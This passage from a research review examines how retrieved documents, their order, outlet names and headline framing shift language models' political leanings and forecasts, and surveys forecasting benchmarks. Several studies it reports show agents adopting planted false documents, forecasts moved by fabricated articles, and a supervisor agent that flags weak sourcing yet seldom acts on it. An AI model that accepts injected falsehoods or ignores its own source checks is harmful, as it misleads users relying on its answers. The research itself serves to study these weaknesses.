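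The formula fit Llama and Gemma best and Qwen worst. Qwen's most lopsided scores were more lopsided than the formula predicted, so texts that all agree may affect Qwen more than the sum of their separate weights implies. The formula also fit less well on a second task, in which models read biographies and then chose between a man and a woman of the same occupation. For Gemma with five biographies, R² fell to 0.398, possibly because the model often refused to choose.

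These tests use new mixtures but the same 200 questions. The team also applied the weights to an older set of political questions, picking mixtures that should have scored zero. All the scores were closer to zero than with ordinary retrieval. The weights differed somewhat between the two sets, but the pattern across positions was much the same.

The weight given to each position in the list of documents differs between models. On political questions, the first documents count most in Llama and Gemma. Mistral gives more weight to the beginning and end of the list, and Qwen spreads its weight fairly evenly. On the gender task, Qwen relies more on later documents, so a model's weights for one subject may not hold for another. Each position counts for less as the list gets longer. With five biographies, a few weights were negative, meaning a document at that position pushed the answers slightly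 away from its own side.

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, also found that evidence near the start of the input had more influence. The study used 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and paragraphs from real web pages that averaged 384 words. Forecasting systems that list the most relevant article first, such as the one by Halawi and colleagues, may therefore give that article's slant extra weight.

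### What ordinary retrieval did to the models' leanings

The researchers also ran the models with an ordinary search of a collection split equally between liberal and conservative statements. Llama's score went from −0.72 without documents to −0.26 with two, −0.24 with three and −0.25 with five. *ReFaRAG*, an earlier paper by Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, found a similar change, from −0.74 to −0.33, with one document and different questions.

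Gemma's and Mistral's scores are misleading on their own because both models refused most questions when they had no documents. The table below converts the published scores and refusal rates into numbers of answers.

| Model | Documents | Liberal | Conservative | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | none | 172 | 28 | 0 |
| Llama | five | 125 | 75 | 0 |
| Qwen | none | 180 | 20 | 0 |
| Qwen | five | 142 | 58 | 0 |
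| Mistral | none | 57 | 12 | 131 |
| Mistral | five | 132 | 59 | 9 |
| Gemma | none | 21 | 1 | 178 |
| Gemma | five | 80 | 53 | 67 |

With retrieval, the liberal share of Mistral's answers dropped from 83% to 69%. Its score still moved in the liberal direction, from −0.225 to −0.365, because it answered many more questions. The liberal share of Gemma's answers dropped from 95% to 60%, though the 95% is based on only 22 answers. Retrieving a mixed set of texts made all four models' answers less one-sided, and two of the models took a side much more often.

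### Choosing documents with the formula

Once the weights are known, a system can choose documents that bring the predicted score close to zero. Zhao and colleagues built an optimizer called FARO, which looks for the most relevant documents that keep the score between −0.1 and +0.1.

The difficulty is that the score depends on all 200 questions together, so the best choice for one question depends on the choices for the others. FARO gets around this by adding a bonus or penalty to each document's relevance. The adjusted value is

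relevance − (μ/n) × w × a,

where a is +1 for a conservative document and −1 for a liberal one, w is the weight of the place it would fill, and μ sets the strength of the correction. With μ fixed, the optimizer can solve each question separately, using a standard method for assigning items to places. It tries 81 values of μ from −20 to 20, discards those whose predicted score is out of bounds, and keeps the one with the highest total relevance.

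With the illustrative weights above, μ = −20 gives a conservative document a bonus of (20/200) × 0.5 = 0.05 in first place and 0.03 in second. Liberal documents lose the same amounts. If a liberal document has a relevance of 0.90 and a conservative one 0.83, the conservative document scores higher for first place (0.88 to 0.85), but the liberal one scores higher for second (0.87 to 0.86). Both documents stay, and the conservative one goes first. FARO's measure of relevance ignores order, so changing only the order doesn't lower it.

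The table gives the political scores the models produced with the chosen documents. Relevance is 1 if the system keeps the most relevant of its 20 candidates and 0 if it keeps the least relevant.

| Model | Documents | Ordinary retrieval | FARO | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2 | −0.26 | −0.04 | 0.98 |
| Llama | 3 | −0.24 | −0.06 | 1.00 |
| Llama | 5 | −0.25 | +0.04 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 2 | −0.35 | +0.05 | 0.91 |
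| Mistral | 3 | −0.36 | +0.04 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 5 | −0.365 | +0.08 | 0.89 |
| Qwen | 2 | −0.38 | +0.14 | 0.82 |
| Qwen | 3 | −0.47 | +0.05 | 0.81 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.42 | −0.04 | 0.88 |
| Gemma | 2 | −0.145 | −0.155 | 1.00 |
| Gemma | 3 | −0.175 | −0.14 | 1.00 |
| Gemma | 5 | −0.135 | −0.13 | 1.00 |

FARO met its target in eight of the twelve cases. It overshot for Qwen with two documents and hardly changed Gemma's score. Gemma's relevance was 1.00, probably because the formula predicted that the most relevant documents would already bring the score within bounds, so FARO kept them. The formula had fitted Gemma well, but an average error of a few hundredths is large relative to a tolerance of 0.1. Linear programming, a conventional optimization method, gave similar results where it worked but found no solution for Qwen with three or five documents.

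FARO also needs every document labeled by political side, which is easy with TwinViews and much harder with news. It controls only the average slant across questions, so a system that gave the liberal answer to all 100 questions on economics and the conservative answer to all 100 on crime would get a perfect score of zero.

### Changing the retriever

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, changed the search engine itself, whereas FARO only rearranges the results. Their retriever is an embedder, a small model that converts questions and documents into lists of numbers and returns the document whose numbers are closest to the question's. They trained copies of it to place conservative documents nearer to political questions and liberal documents farther away. They varied the amount of training to produce 60 versions for politics and 60 for gender, then tested 20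 political versions of different slants with six language models.

Each model received one document per question, from a collection of social media posts, news articles, congressional newsletters and other political texts. The relationship was again close to a straight line in all six models. This result is more informative than the one-document line in the Zhao experiments, which a coin toss guaranteed. The measurement was rougher, though, because GPT-4o-mini judged which side each document took. In a trial, it agreed with human annotators only 60% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 64% of the time.

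Bringing a model's score to zero usually required a slanted retriever. Conservative documents had to outnumber liberal ones by 40 percentage points for Llama 8B and by 53 for Mistral. Llama 405B needed a surplus of only 4 points, even though its leaning without documents (−0.81) was about as strong as theirs, because its score responded more to the retrieved documents. A line between its score with the original retriever, which leaned liberal (−0.43), and the point where its score reached zero has a slope of roughly 1.0, compared with 0.6 for Llama 8B and 0.1 for Gemma 27B. An embedder with 109 million parameters could therefore offset the leaning of a model almost 4,000 times its size.

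No version of the retriever could bring Qwen 2 7B's score to zero, because the model leaned strongly and responded little to documents. Retraining also made some retrievers worse at finding relevant documents. On a standard measure of whether the top result is relevant, the version that balanced Llama 8B fell from 0.526 to 0.481, while the one that balanced Gemma 27B did not fall.

Kim and colleagues also tried picking at random from the top three or eight documents, but this did not noticeably change the slant on either the political or the gender questions. Most of the top documents leaned the same way, so a random choice among them did too. A news search that returns fifteen articles with a shared slant would have the same problem.

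### Temperature and ideological vocabulary

Slant in free-form answers can appear in the vocabulary as well as in the conclusion. Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, studied this with about 1,100 academic articles on COVID-19. Some promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine, and the rest followed accepted medical standards. The researchers extracted 1,000 pairs of words that often occur close together, then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to group pairs that tend to appear in the same articles. For each group of pairs, an expert read typical articles and described the ideology they expressed.

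*How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (Salari, Amamou and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study using the same articles, tested four models at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The models' answers resembled the ideological articles more closely when the models had retrieved such articles, and the resemblance was generally weakest at 0.1.

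The differences between temperatures were small, however. In Qwen 2.5, similarity of meaning stayed between 0.85 and 0.864 at every temperature, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Lowering the temperature to make the output less random therefore does little to keep slanted language out. The prompt had a larger effect, with an effect size of 0.57 to 0.70 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.16 to 0.24 for temperature. But one of the two prompts described the ideology and told the model to reflect it, so much of that effect comes from the model following instructions.

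Similarity is also a doubtful measure of ideology. One of the study's scales runs from articles promoting hydroxychloroquine to articles about the pandemic's effect on mental health. An answer about mental health will resemble the second group whatever its viewpoint, and an answer that quotes claims about hydroxychloroquine to rebut them will resemble the first. In the same way, a newspaper can raise its Republican score by quoting an attack on the "death tax". The experiments that offered two answers at least show which side the model chose.

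### Obedience or persuasion?

The Zhao prompt told the models to choose an answer "based on the CONTEXT", meaning the retrieved documents, so a model that picks the conservative answer after reading one conservative statement is following the instruction. The documents and the answers also come from the same collection, so the model may only need to pick the answer that most resembles the text. A large weight could therefore reflect instruction-following, text matching, persuasion or some mixture of the three. The prompt used by Kim and colleagues included the same instruction only when there was a document, so the instruction may have caused part of the change seen with retrieval.

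Models may add their own political slant even when told to rely only on a supplied article. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions about 21,727 news articles using only the article. Between 8% and 21% of the sentences in the answers had no support in the article or contradicted it. A classifier labeled 67.5% of these sentences left-leaning, and 63.2% when the article came from a right-leaning source. However, the classifier was trained on whole articles and made a fair number of mistakes even on those, so its labels for single sentences are unreliable. A classifier that labels sentences left-leaning too often would produce the same pattern.

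When a model is forced to choose, it may give the same letter whether it slightly prefers an answer or is certain of it. A small shift caused by the documents can therefore look like a complete change of mind, whereas in a forecast it might move the probability from 49% to 51%. Documents can also lead a model to take a side when it would otherwise have declined. In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 refused to state a position on gun control 83% of the time, but stopped refusing once the prompt included any arguments, even balanced ones.

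*MillStone* also helps check whether the effects of documents add up, because it used human-written arguments on 107 American controversies and tested larger models. On average, answers shifted roughly in proportion to the share of arguments on each side, but on individual issues they often did not. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers on whether historic statues should come down were evenly split without arguments and almost unanimous when all the arguments favored one side. If the effects simply added up, three arguments on one side and one on the other would produce about 75% agreement with the majority. Agreement was 93% when the majority favored removal and 59% when the majority opposed removal.

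Llama 405B's answers about the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, were an even clearer exception. The model judged the law negatively every time when all four arguments were negative, but only 6.7% of the time when one of them was positive. If the arguments had equal effects that added up, one positive argument could not have lowered the share below 75%. Triedman and Shmatikov also found cases in which arguments pushed a model away from the side they supported. The formula probably works as well as it does because it averages over 200 questions, and it may be inaccurate for any single one.

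Repetition also breaks the addition rule. When Naphade gave models documents that all opposed their initial answer, different documents reversed 63 to 68% of answers, and paraphrases of a single document reversed 70 to 77%. The answers that changed did so after about 1.3 to 1.5 different documents or 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. Paraphrases were therefore weaker at first but changed more answers in the end.

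The four models in the main experiment are small, and studies conflict on how size matters. Kim and colleagues found that the largest Llama responded most to political texts, whereas Naphade concludes that larger models are less affected by evidence. In Naphade's data, the average shift was 0.0074 for Llama 70B and 0.075 for an 8-billion-parameter model. But the Llama figure almost equals the rise in its average probability of "yes", from 0.681 to 0.688, and shifts in opposite directions cancel out in that average. The same Llama changed its answer 63% of the time when every document opposed its initial one, so greater size evidently did not make it immune to one-sided evidence.

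A score of zero means that the answers are evenly split, not that they are accurate. Zhao and colleagues say that balance is a target only because they built their questions to have two equally plausible answers. The outcomes of forecasting questions need not split evenly. If 30 of 200 bills before a legislature will pass, a system tuned to answer "yes" as often as "no" will be wrong about at least 70 of them.

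## Whether models react to the outlet's name or to the wording

Zhao and colleagues used political statements with no named publisher in their experiments. News articles usually name one, so their slant can affect a model's answer through the outlet's name or through the wording. A model may react to the name because its training data included plenty of opinion about outlets such as Fox News and the BBC. An AP report that appears on four websites should have the same effect each time if only the wording matters, but could have different effects if the name matters too.

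Researchers separate the two routes by changing the name on a fixed text, or by rewording the news of a fixed event.

### The same statement from different authors

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, kept the text fixed and changed only the stated author. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large) each wrote 50 short statements about the right position to hold on each of 24 topics, such as vaccination mandates and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements on a scale from 0 to 1, ten times over, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Each time, the prompt described the author differently. It gave no author, "a person", a person from the US, France or China, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name.

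When no author was given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6.2 percentage points. On politics and international relations, agreement fell by 24.4 points in DeepSeek, 14.2 in Grok 2, 4.5 in Mistral (not statistically significant) and 2.6 in o3-mini. Attributing the statements to an unnamed language model changed agreement by less than one point on average.

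Some ratings fell to 0 when the source's country was named. DeepSeek gave a statement in favor of Taiwan's independence 0.85 when it came from "a person" and 0 when it came from a person from China, on the grounds that someone from China should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 gave a statement in favor of universal public healthcare 0.95 when it came from "a person" and 0 when it came from a person from the USA.

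Germani and Spitale conclude that the models attribute a government's position to its citizens and judge the statement by that position. This explanation fits the healthcare example better than general hostility to Chinese authors does. It also better fits the ratings on the war in Gaza, where DeepSeek agreed slightly more with supposedly Chinese authors (by 1.2 points) and slightly less with supposedly American ones (by 1.5). The pattern could come from the text the models were trained on or from later training meant to make them cautious about politics, and the experiment does not show which.

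These results apply only loosely to news. The statements were opinions, and the models already agreed with them almost completely, so ratings had far more room to fall than to rise. A person from China is also a much vaguer source than a particular newspaper.

### Two articles on the same event

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested real outlets in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*. Their dataset, AllSides-2024, contains 1,340 pairs of 2024 news articles from 169 outlets, collected from AllSides. Each pair covers the same event, with one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. GPT-4o wrote a question for each pair that both articles could answer. In a sample of 50 pairs, human annotators judged the two articles equally relevant 94% of the time.

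Each model received a question and both articles, and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and calculated

citation index = 100 × (left − right)/(left + right),

where left and right are the numbers of citations to each side. They also asked the models to classify articles as left or right from the text, the outlet's name, or both. Guessing would be correct half the time.

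| Model | Citation index | Correct from text | Correct from text and name | Correct from name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.15 | 63.6% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.81 | 58.3% | 79.1% | 97.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.69 | 58.6% | 68.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 10.64 | 56.5% | 72.1% | 92.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.97 | 54.4% | 60.7% | 81.3% |

All five models cited the left-leaning article slightly more often. Even Qwen 2.5 14B, which had the highest index, gave 55.3% of its citations to left-leaning articles and 44.7% to right-leaning ones.

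To test whether the models were reacting to the outlets' names or to the text, Dai and colleagues removed the names from the articles, then put them back on the wrong ones. If the text contributes c to the index and the names contribute s, the index should be c + s with the correct names, c without names, and c − s with the names swapped. Each step should therefore lower the index by s, and the two drops were close to equal. A slight preference for the left-leaning text remained when the names were hidden, so c was small but not zero. The pattern was the same when the questions themselves had a political slant.

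The classification results are weaker evidence that models cannot recognize slant in text, because the correct answers came from AllSides's ratings of whole outlets. A model that has learned those ratings can label nearly every article correctly from the outlet's name. A neutral report from a left-leaning outlet also counts as left, and no reader could tell that from the passages, which averaged about 90 words. Some of the apparent failures are probably faults in the labels. Others come from guessing one side too often. From the text alone, GPT-4o-mini labeled 74% of the left-leaning articles as left, but also 57% of the right-leaning ones.

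Outlet names had little effect on ordinary retrieval programs. Dai and colleagues tested BM25, which matches keywords, and five embedding models. With the correct names, the programs' citation indexes ranged from −2.8 to +1.6, and swapping the names changed none of them by more than 1.7 points. Adding a language model to a search system may therefore introduce a preference among outlets that the search step lacks.

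Real search engines can still return slanted results. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) cites earlier research in which Google tended to show more left-leaning sources, and *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that the news sites AI search engines cite lean left. By contrast, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found that 57% of 153 news outlet citations by an Icelandic service went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. Audits like these cannot separate the effect of an outlet's name from the effects of the text and of which articles were available.

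### Reputations and invented sources

Larger models seem to react more strongly to outlets' names. In the citation study, GPT-4o had a higher index than GPT-4o-mini, and Qwen 14B had a higher index than Qwen 7B. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference among twelve models. The researchers put different outlets' names on pairs of stories with the same content and asked the models which story had higher journalistic standards. The smallest Llama and Qwen models had weak preferences, while the larger ones had strong preferences that mostly agreed with each other.

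Khan and colleagues gave the models a left, a center and a right article on each of 3,855 events from AllSides. Most models chose left and center outlets more often than right-leaning ones. When a right-leaning article appeared under the name of a left or center outlet, the models chose it much more readily. The models also tended not to choose right-leaning articles when no outlet was named, so names did not account for the whole preference.

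It is unclear how the models acquired these preferences. Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text for outlets' names near the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared more often than CNN or the BBC, but the models ranked it low and the other two high. Later training also affects these preferences. A version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 had markedly different preferences from the standard version.

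A model also has to recognize the name for it to have this effect. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its handle on the social network X, @apfactcheck. Models also treated an outlet described by its age differently from one described by its founding year, even though the two descriptions were equivalent.

*Whose Facts Win?* tested 13 open models with invented sources, which had no reputations for the models to rely on. The researchers gave each model two conflicting facts about a fictional person, building or event, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attached sources to the facts. The models generally favored government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations. When the researchers added the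 option "Can't be answered", 11 of the 13 models kept the same order of preference. Models can therefore react to the kind of institution behind a claim without knowing anything about its politics.

Asking models to be neutral did not help. Dai and colleagues told models to keep their answers and citations unbiased, and in a second version told them to analyze each article's political bias first. Both instructions increased the models' preference for left-leaning outlets in nearly all cases. Khan and colleagues found that telling models not to favor any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened their preference.

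### One event under five headlines

*Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* tested the effect of wording with five Chinese headlines for each of 30 real and 30 invented events. One was plain, one had a negative verb, one combined emotional wording with an approximate number, one put the event in a positive light, and one restated it in the passive voice. Four models from different developers (DeepSeek-v4-flash, MiMo-v2.5-pro, Dots3-note-preview and LongCat-2.0) rated how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was, both on five-point scales. The table compares the ratings for the other four headlines with those for the plain one.

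| Model | Negative verb: misleading | Emotional: severity | Positive: severity | Severity bias removed by article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | +1.06 | +0.65 | −0.47 | 75% |
| Dots | +0.85 | +0.88 | −0.52 | 80% |
| MiMo | +0.70 | +0.76 | −0.47 | 54% |
| LongCat | +0.33 | +0.71 | −0.34 | 64% |

The differences in the first column may not reflect bias, because a loaded headline is more misleading and deserves a higher rating. Twenty human raters also found the headlines with negative verbs more misleading, by 0.76 points. The differences in the severity ratings are the real problem, because the event was the same every time.

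Supplying the full article reduced the severity bias but did not remove it. If the percentages in the last column apply to the emotional headlines, those headlines still raised severity by about 0.16 points in DeepSeek, 0.18 in Dots, 0.26 in LongCat and 0.35 in MiMo. A forecasting system gets this reduction only for articles it opens. An agent that chooses what to read from headlines and short snippets, like the one in *AlphaBet*, makes that choice before it sees the full text.

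The emotional headlines raised the models' severity ratings even though the models rated them about as misleading as the headlines with negative verbs. Recognizing loaded language is evidently not enough to correct for it. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026) makes known changes to a news text's evaluative words, its description of who did what, and the prominence of its details, then separately scores whether a model can recognize the framing and whether it can undo it.

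The emotional headlines in the headline study also replaced exact numbers with approximate ones, so part of their effect could come from the loss of information. The averages have no confidence intervals, and the models already knew of some of the real events. But the results followed the same pattern for invented events and for 29 pairs of published headlines, where the manipulative version raised severity by 0.19 to 0.54 points.

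Strong framing is also common enough to matter. Among 63,926 Chinese headlines from 2026, 6.8% of those from the state news agency Xinhua and 17.2% of those from the regional site Jingchu Net fell into the researchers' two strongest framing categories.

Models' reactions to wording may be a poor guide to people's. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), researchers used a language model to replace emotive words in opinion headlines from the liberal broadcaster MSNBC, then asked conservatives how trustworthy the headlines were. The outlet stayed the same. Language models role-playing as conservatives overestimated how much the rewording would increase trust.

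### Why publisher labels made no difference in forecasts

One forecasting experiment found no effect from outlet names. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) gave small models invented articles that supported "yes". The forecasts rose by 0.215 when the articles carried the names of major news agencies, 0.212 with the names of obscure websites, and 0.214 with the names of the outlets most common in the archive.

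Model size cannot be the whole explanation, because the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, reacted to outlet names in other tasks but not in these forecasts. It was also tested in both studies of real outlets. Names affected its citations, and Khan and colleagues count it among the models with stronger preferences.

An outlet's name may have more influence in some tasks than in others. When a model has to choose between two equally relevant articles, even a weak preference for an outlet can determine its choice. In the forecasting task, the invented articles all supported the same conclusion, so the model didn't have to decide which publisher to believe. A name could affect the forecast only by changing how much weight the model gave that conclusion.

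Such a change could also be too small to notice. Qwen 2.5 7B gave 52.5% of its citations to left-leaning articles, 5% more than an even split. If names changed an article's weight in a forecast by a similar proportion, a shift of 0.215 would change by about 0.01, which would leave it within its 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.23. The forecasting result rules out a large effect of names, but not one as small as the effect on this model's citations.

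The prominence of the name probably matters too. Germani and Spitale named the author in the instruction itself, and Khan and colleagues asked about journalistic standards, which comes close to asking the model to consider reputation. The forecasting system condensed each article into bullet points before forecasting, which may have removed the publisher's name. Even if the name remained, nothing in the task drew attention to it.

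Condensing documents does not always remove the effect of their source, though. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested research agents that search repeatedly and summarize what they find before writing a report. They gave the agents false documents attributed to institutions of different standing. When given one such document, the agents adopted its false conclusion in 54.7% of reports on average. The rate varied substantially with the institution's authority and with the document's style, such as a scientific paper or a blog post. Because the researchers generated a separate document for each institution, differences in wording may account for some of the variation between institutions.

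Another difference is that Dai and colleagues swapped the labels of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, whereas the forecasting experiment compared famous publishers with obscure ones. A model could react to an outlet's politics but not its fame, although the results with invented newspapers suggest that models react to fame too.

Newer forecasting systems do not appear to examine sources much more closely. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) found that models questioned an invented event in only 4 to 6% of their explanations. They also found that a supervisor agent noted weak sourcing in 29% of runs but seldom acted on it. An experiment to settle the conflict would use the same model, articles and outlet names for both citations and forecasts, and vary whether the names reach the final prompt.

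### Reasonable discounting and prejudice

A reader who treats every outlet alike ignores useful information. If one newspaper has been right about troop movements far more often than another, its next report deserves more weight. Dai and colleagues argue similarly against hiding outlets' names, because doing so would make it harder for a model to tell an established newspaper from an unknown website.

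How much it is reasonable to discount an outlet's report depends on what the outlet reports as well as on its record. Suppose again that 20% of besieged towns fall. A neutral outlet reports an advance at 70% of the towns that will fall and 30% of those that will hold. Another outlet, which favors stories about offensives, reports an advance at 90% and 60% of those same groups, as in the earlier example.

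| Report | Forecast after the neutral outlet | Forecast after the slanted outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | 37% | 27% |
| No advance | 10% | 6% |

A sensible reader gives less weight to the slanted outlet's reports of an advance, because it reports advances readily. But when that outlet reports no advance, the reader should change their estimate more than if the neutral outlet had reported the same, because a report that goes against its source's usual slant is stronger evidence.

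DeepSeek did almost the reverse in the Taiwan example. If Chinese authors are likely to favor Beijing's position, a statement by one of them against that position deserves more attention, but the model's rating fell to zero. Its explanation cited the One-China principle. It did not mention doubt that a Chinese person wrote the statement, which could have been a defensible reason for the rating.

The relevance of a source's name also depends on whether readers have to take the author's word for something. The reliability of a report that soldiers crossed a river depends on the outlet's honesty and access, so the outlet's name is relevant. Readers can judge an argument for universal healthcare on its reasons, and the author's nationality doesn't make those reasons better or worse. Most of the statements rated by the models in Germani and Spitale's study were arguments, which makes the large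 drops in ratings hard to justify. News articles usually contain both facts and arguments, so some attention to the outlet's name is reasonable.

The preference for left-leaning outlets is harder to judge. If the left-leaning outlets in AllSides-2024 have better records for accuracy than the right-leaning ones, citing them more often could be reasonable. Swapping the names shows that the model relies on them, but not whether it is wrong to do so. The press release for the Germani and Spitale study, published by the German science news service idw, suggests asking a model the same question with and without the source and treating a changed answer as a likely sign of bias. This check has the same limitation, because a model that reasonably gave more weight to a reliable newspaper would also fail it.

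A better test of prejudice would compare outlets that have equally good records but opposite politics. Loru and colleagues came close to this by looking at sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, and found that models wrongly rejected the right-leaning ones more often than the others. But NewsGuard's "reliable" category covers a range of scores, and the right-leaning sites may have been nearer the bottom of it.

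## Forecasting benchmarks with and without news

Most of the experiments on names and wording used questions that have no correct answer. Forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong, so researchers can also test whether news makes them more accurate. They do this with benchmarks, which are shared sets of questions for comparing forecasters. By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on the main benchmarks. The benchmark scores do not show how much of that accuracy came from news, or which way the news leaned.

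### How the benchmarks work

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which publishes rounds of 500 questions about the future. Half are market questions from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. A program generates the other half, called dataset questions, from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. Developers may give their systems any tools, including news search.

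Each market question comes with the platform's own price from ten days before the forecast is due. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), explains the scoring using the benchmark's public code and data. ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so that nobody gains from easy questions. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.0830 on 57 questions for which the market scored 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. ForecastBench then adds the market's average score over all questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, to get 0.0596. The published index is (1 − √0.0596) × 100 = 75.6, where 100 is perfect.

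Metaculus runs tournaments in which developers' bots compete with each other and with ten professional forecasters. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes a main tournament every four months, in which the professionals answer some of the bots' questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals gave that outcome 60% and the bots gave it 49%, the bots score about −20.

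PROPHET supplies the news as well as the questions. Tao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *PROPHET*, took questions that Polymarket resolved in January 2025 and collected articles about each from the archive Media Cloud. One part of the benchmark has 612 questions, with an average of 560 articles per question. For each article, the team estimates how much the event it reports raised the probability of the eventual outcome:

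support = P(outcome | do(event)) − P(outcome | do(no event)).

Here "do" means making the event happen, or preventing it, while leaving everything before it unchanged. Suppose a town fell after attackers crossed a river, and that half of all besieged towns are bombarded first. After a bombardment, 80% of towns fall if the attackers cross and 60% if they don't. Without one, the figures are 40% and 20%. The crossing adds 20 points either way, so its support is 0.2. But if attackers cross after 80% of bombardments and only 20% of the time otherwise, then in a simple count 72% of towns fall after a crossing and 28% without one, and much of that 44-point gap comes from the bombardments. Tao and colleagues correct for this by averaging over the events reported in the days just before each article.

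A news report can be slanted and still support the outcome that occurs, or be fair and support the wrong one because events take a surprising turn.

Another benchmark, Prophet Arena, emphasizes calibration and the models' uncertainty.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench still trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 to their 0.081 (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also scored higher than the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system to do so. In August,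 its index on those questions was 76.6, a point above theirs.

The human forecasts in that comparison date from a single round in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human scores stay fixed. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the objection, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the difference in dates becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new human round for fall 2026.

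The market price is harder to beat. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did slightly better than the market, but neither lead is statistically significant after correcting for the 527 tests. Much of the weaker systems' accuracy comes from the price. ForecastBench's own models had a median index of 51.5 on market questions without the price, barely above the 50 they would get by always forecasting 50%. With the price, their median was 68.1, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. A system that stays close to the price reflects traders' beliefs, including any slant they absorbed from the news.

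In newer results from Metaculus (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to luck (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots to the team made it worse, and a team of all 274 trailed by 12 points.

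Bots also do well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete alongside people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, including first, with the summer contest still under way. De Neufville works with a company that builds an AI forecaster. In November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

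None of these results records the slant of the news the systems read. ForecastBench and Metaculus only score forecasts against outcomes, and outside developers who enter ForecastBench don't publish their prompts. Metaculus has compared search providers and found none clearly better, but two providers could lead to equally accurate forecasts that lean in opposite directions. PROPHET keeps the articles, so researchers could score them for slant. The experiment by Khandoga and colleagues on the war in Ukraine separates the news by language, but it covers only one subject.

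### The same questions with and without news

Search can make a very large difference on live events. *Automated Oracle* reports that the AIA Forecaster, the Bridgewater system, had a Brier score of 0.361 on live markets without search and 0.100 with it. The score without search is much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, so the model must often have been confident and wrong. Part of the gain may come from finding other people's odds online. In *TimeSeek*, web search improved the overall results of all ten models tested, although it made forecasts worse in 12% of the combinations of model and date.

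Chinmay Karkar and Paras Chopra compared the effect across subjects in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*. They collected about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold for January to July 2025. They discarded those with little trading, and private ones such as whether a particular user would stay active, which left 392. They drew 150 of these, 25 in each of six categories.

Four models from 2025 answered every question twice, with the same instructions and no search tools. The second time, the prompt also included up to ten news snippets. The researchers found these by entering the question's text into the search service Exa, and allowed only articles from before the question opened. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with the snippets.

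| Category | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 44 → 56 | 48 → 52 | 40 → 68 | 56 → 60 | +12 |
| Sports | 48 → 60 | 48 → 64 | 60 → 56 | 52 → 56 | +7 |
| Politics | 68 → 64 | 64 → 68 | 72 → 68 | 64 → 72 | +1 |
| Geopolitics | 84 → 80 | 84 → 80 | 88 → 76 | 84 → 84 | −5 |
| Technology | 68 → 52 | 64 → 48 | 72 → 64 | 68 → 68 | −10 |
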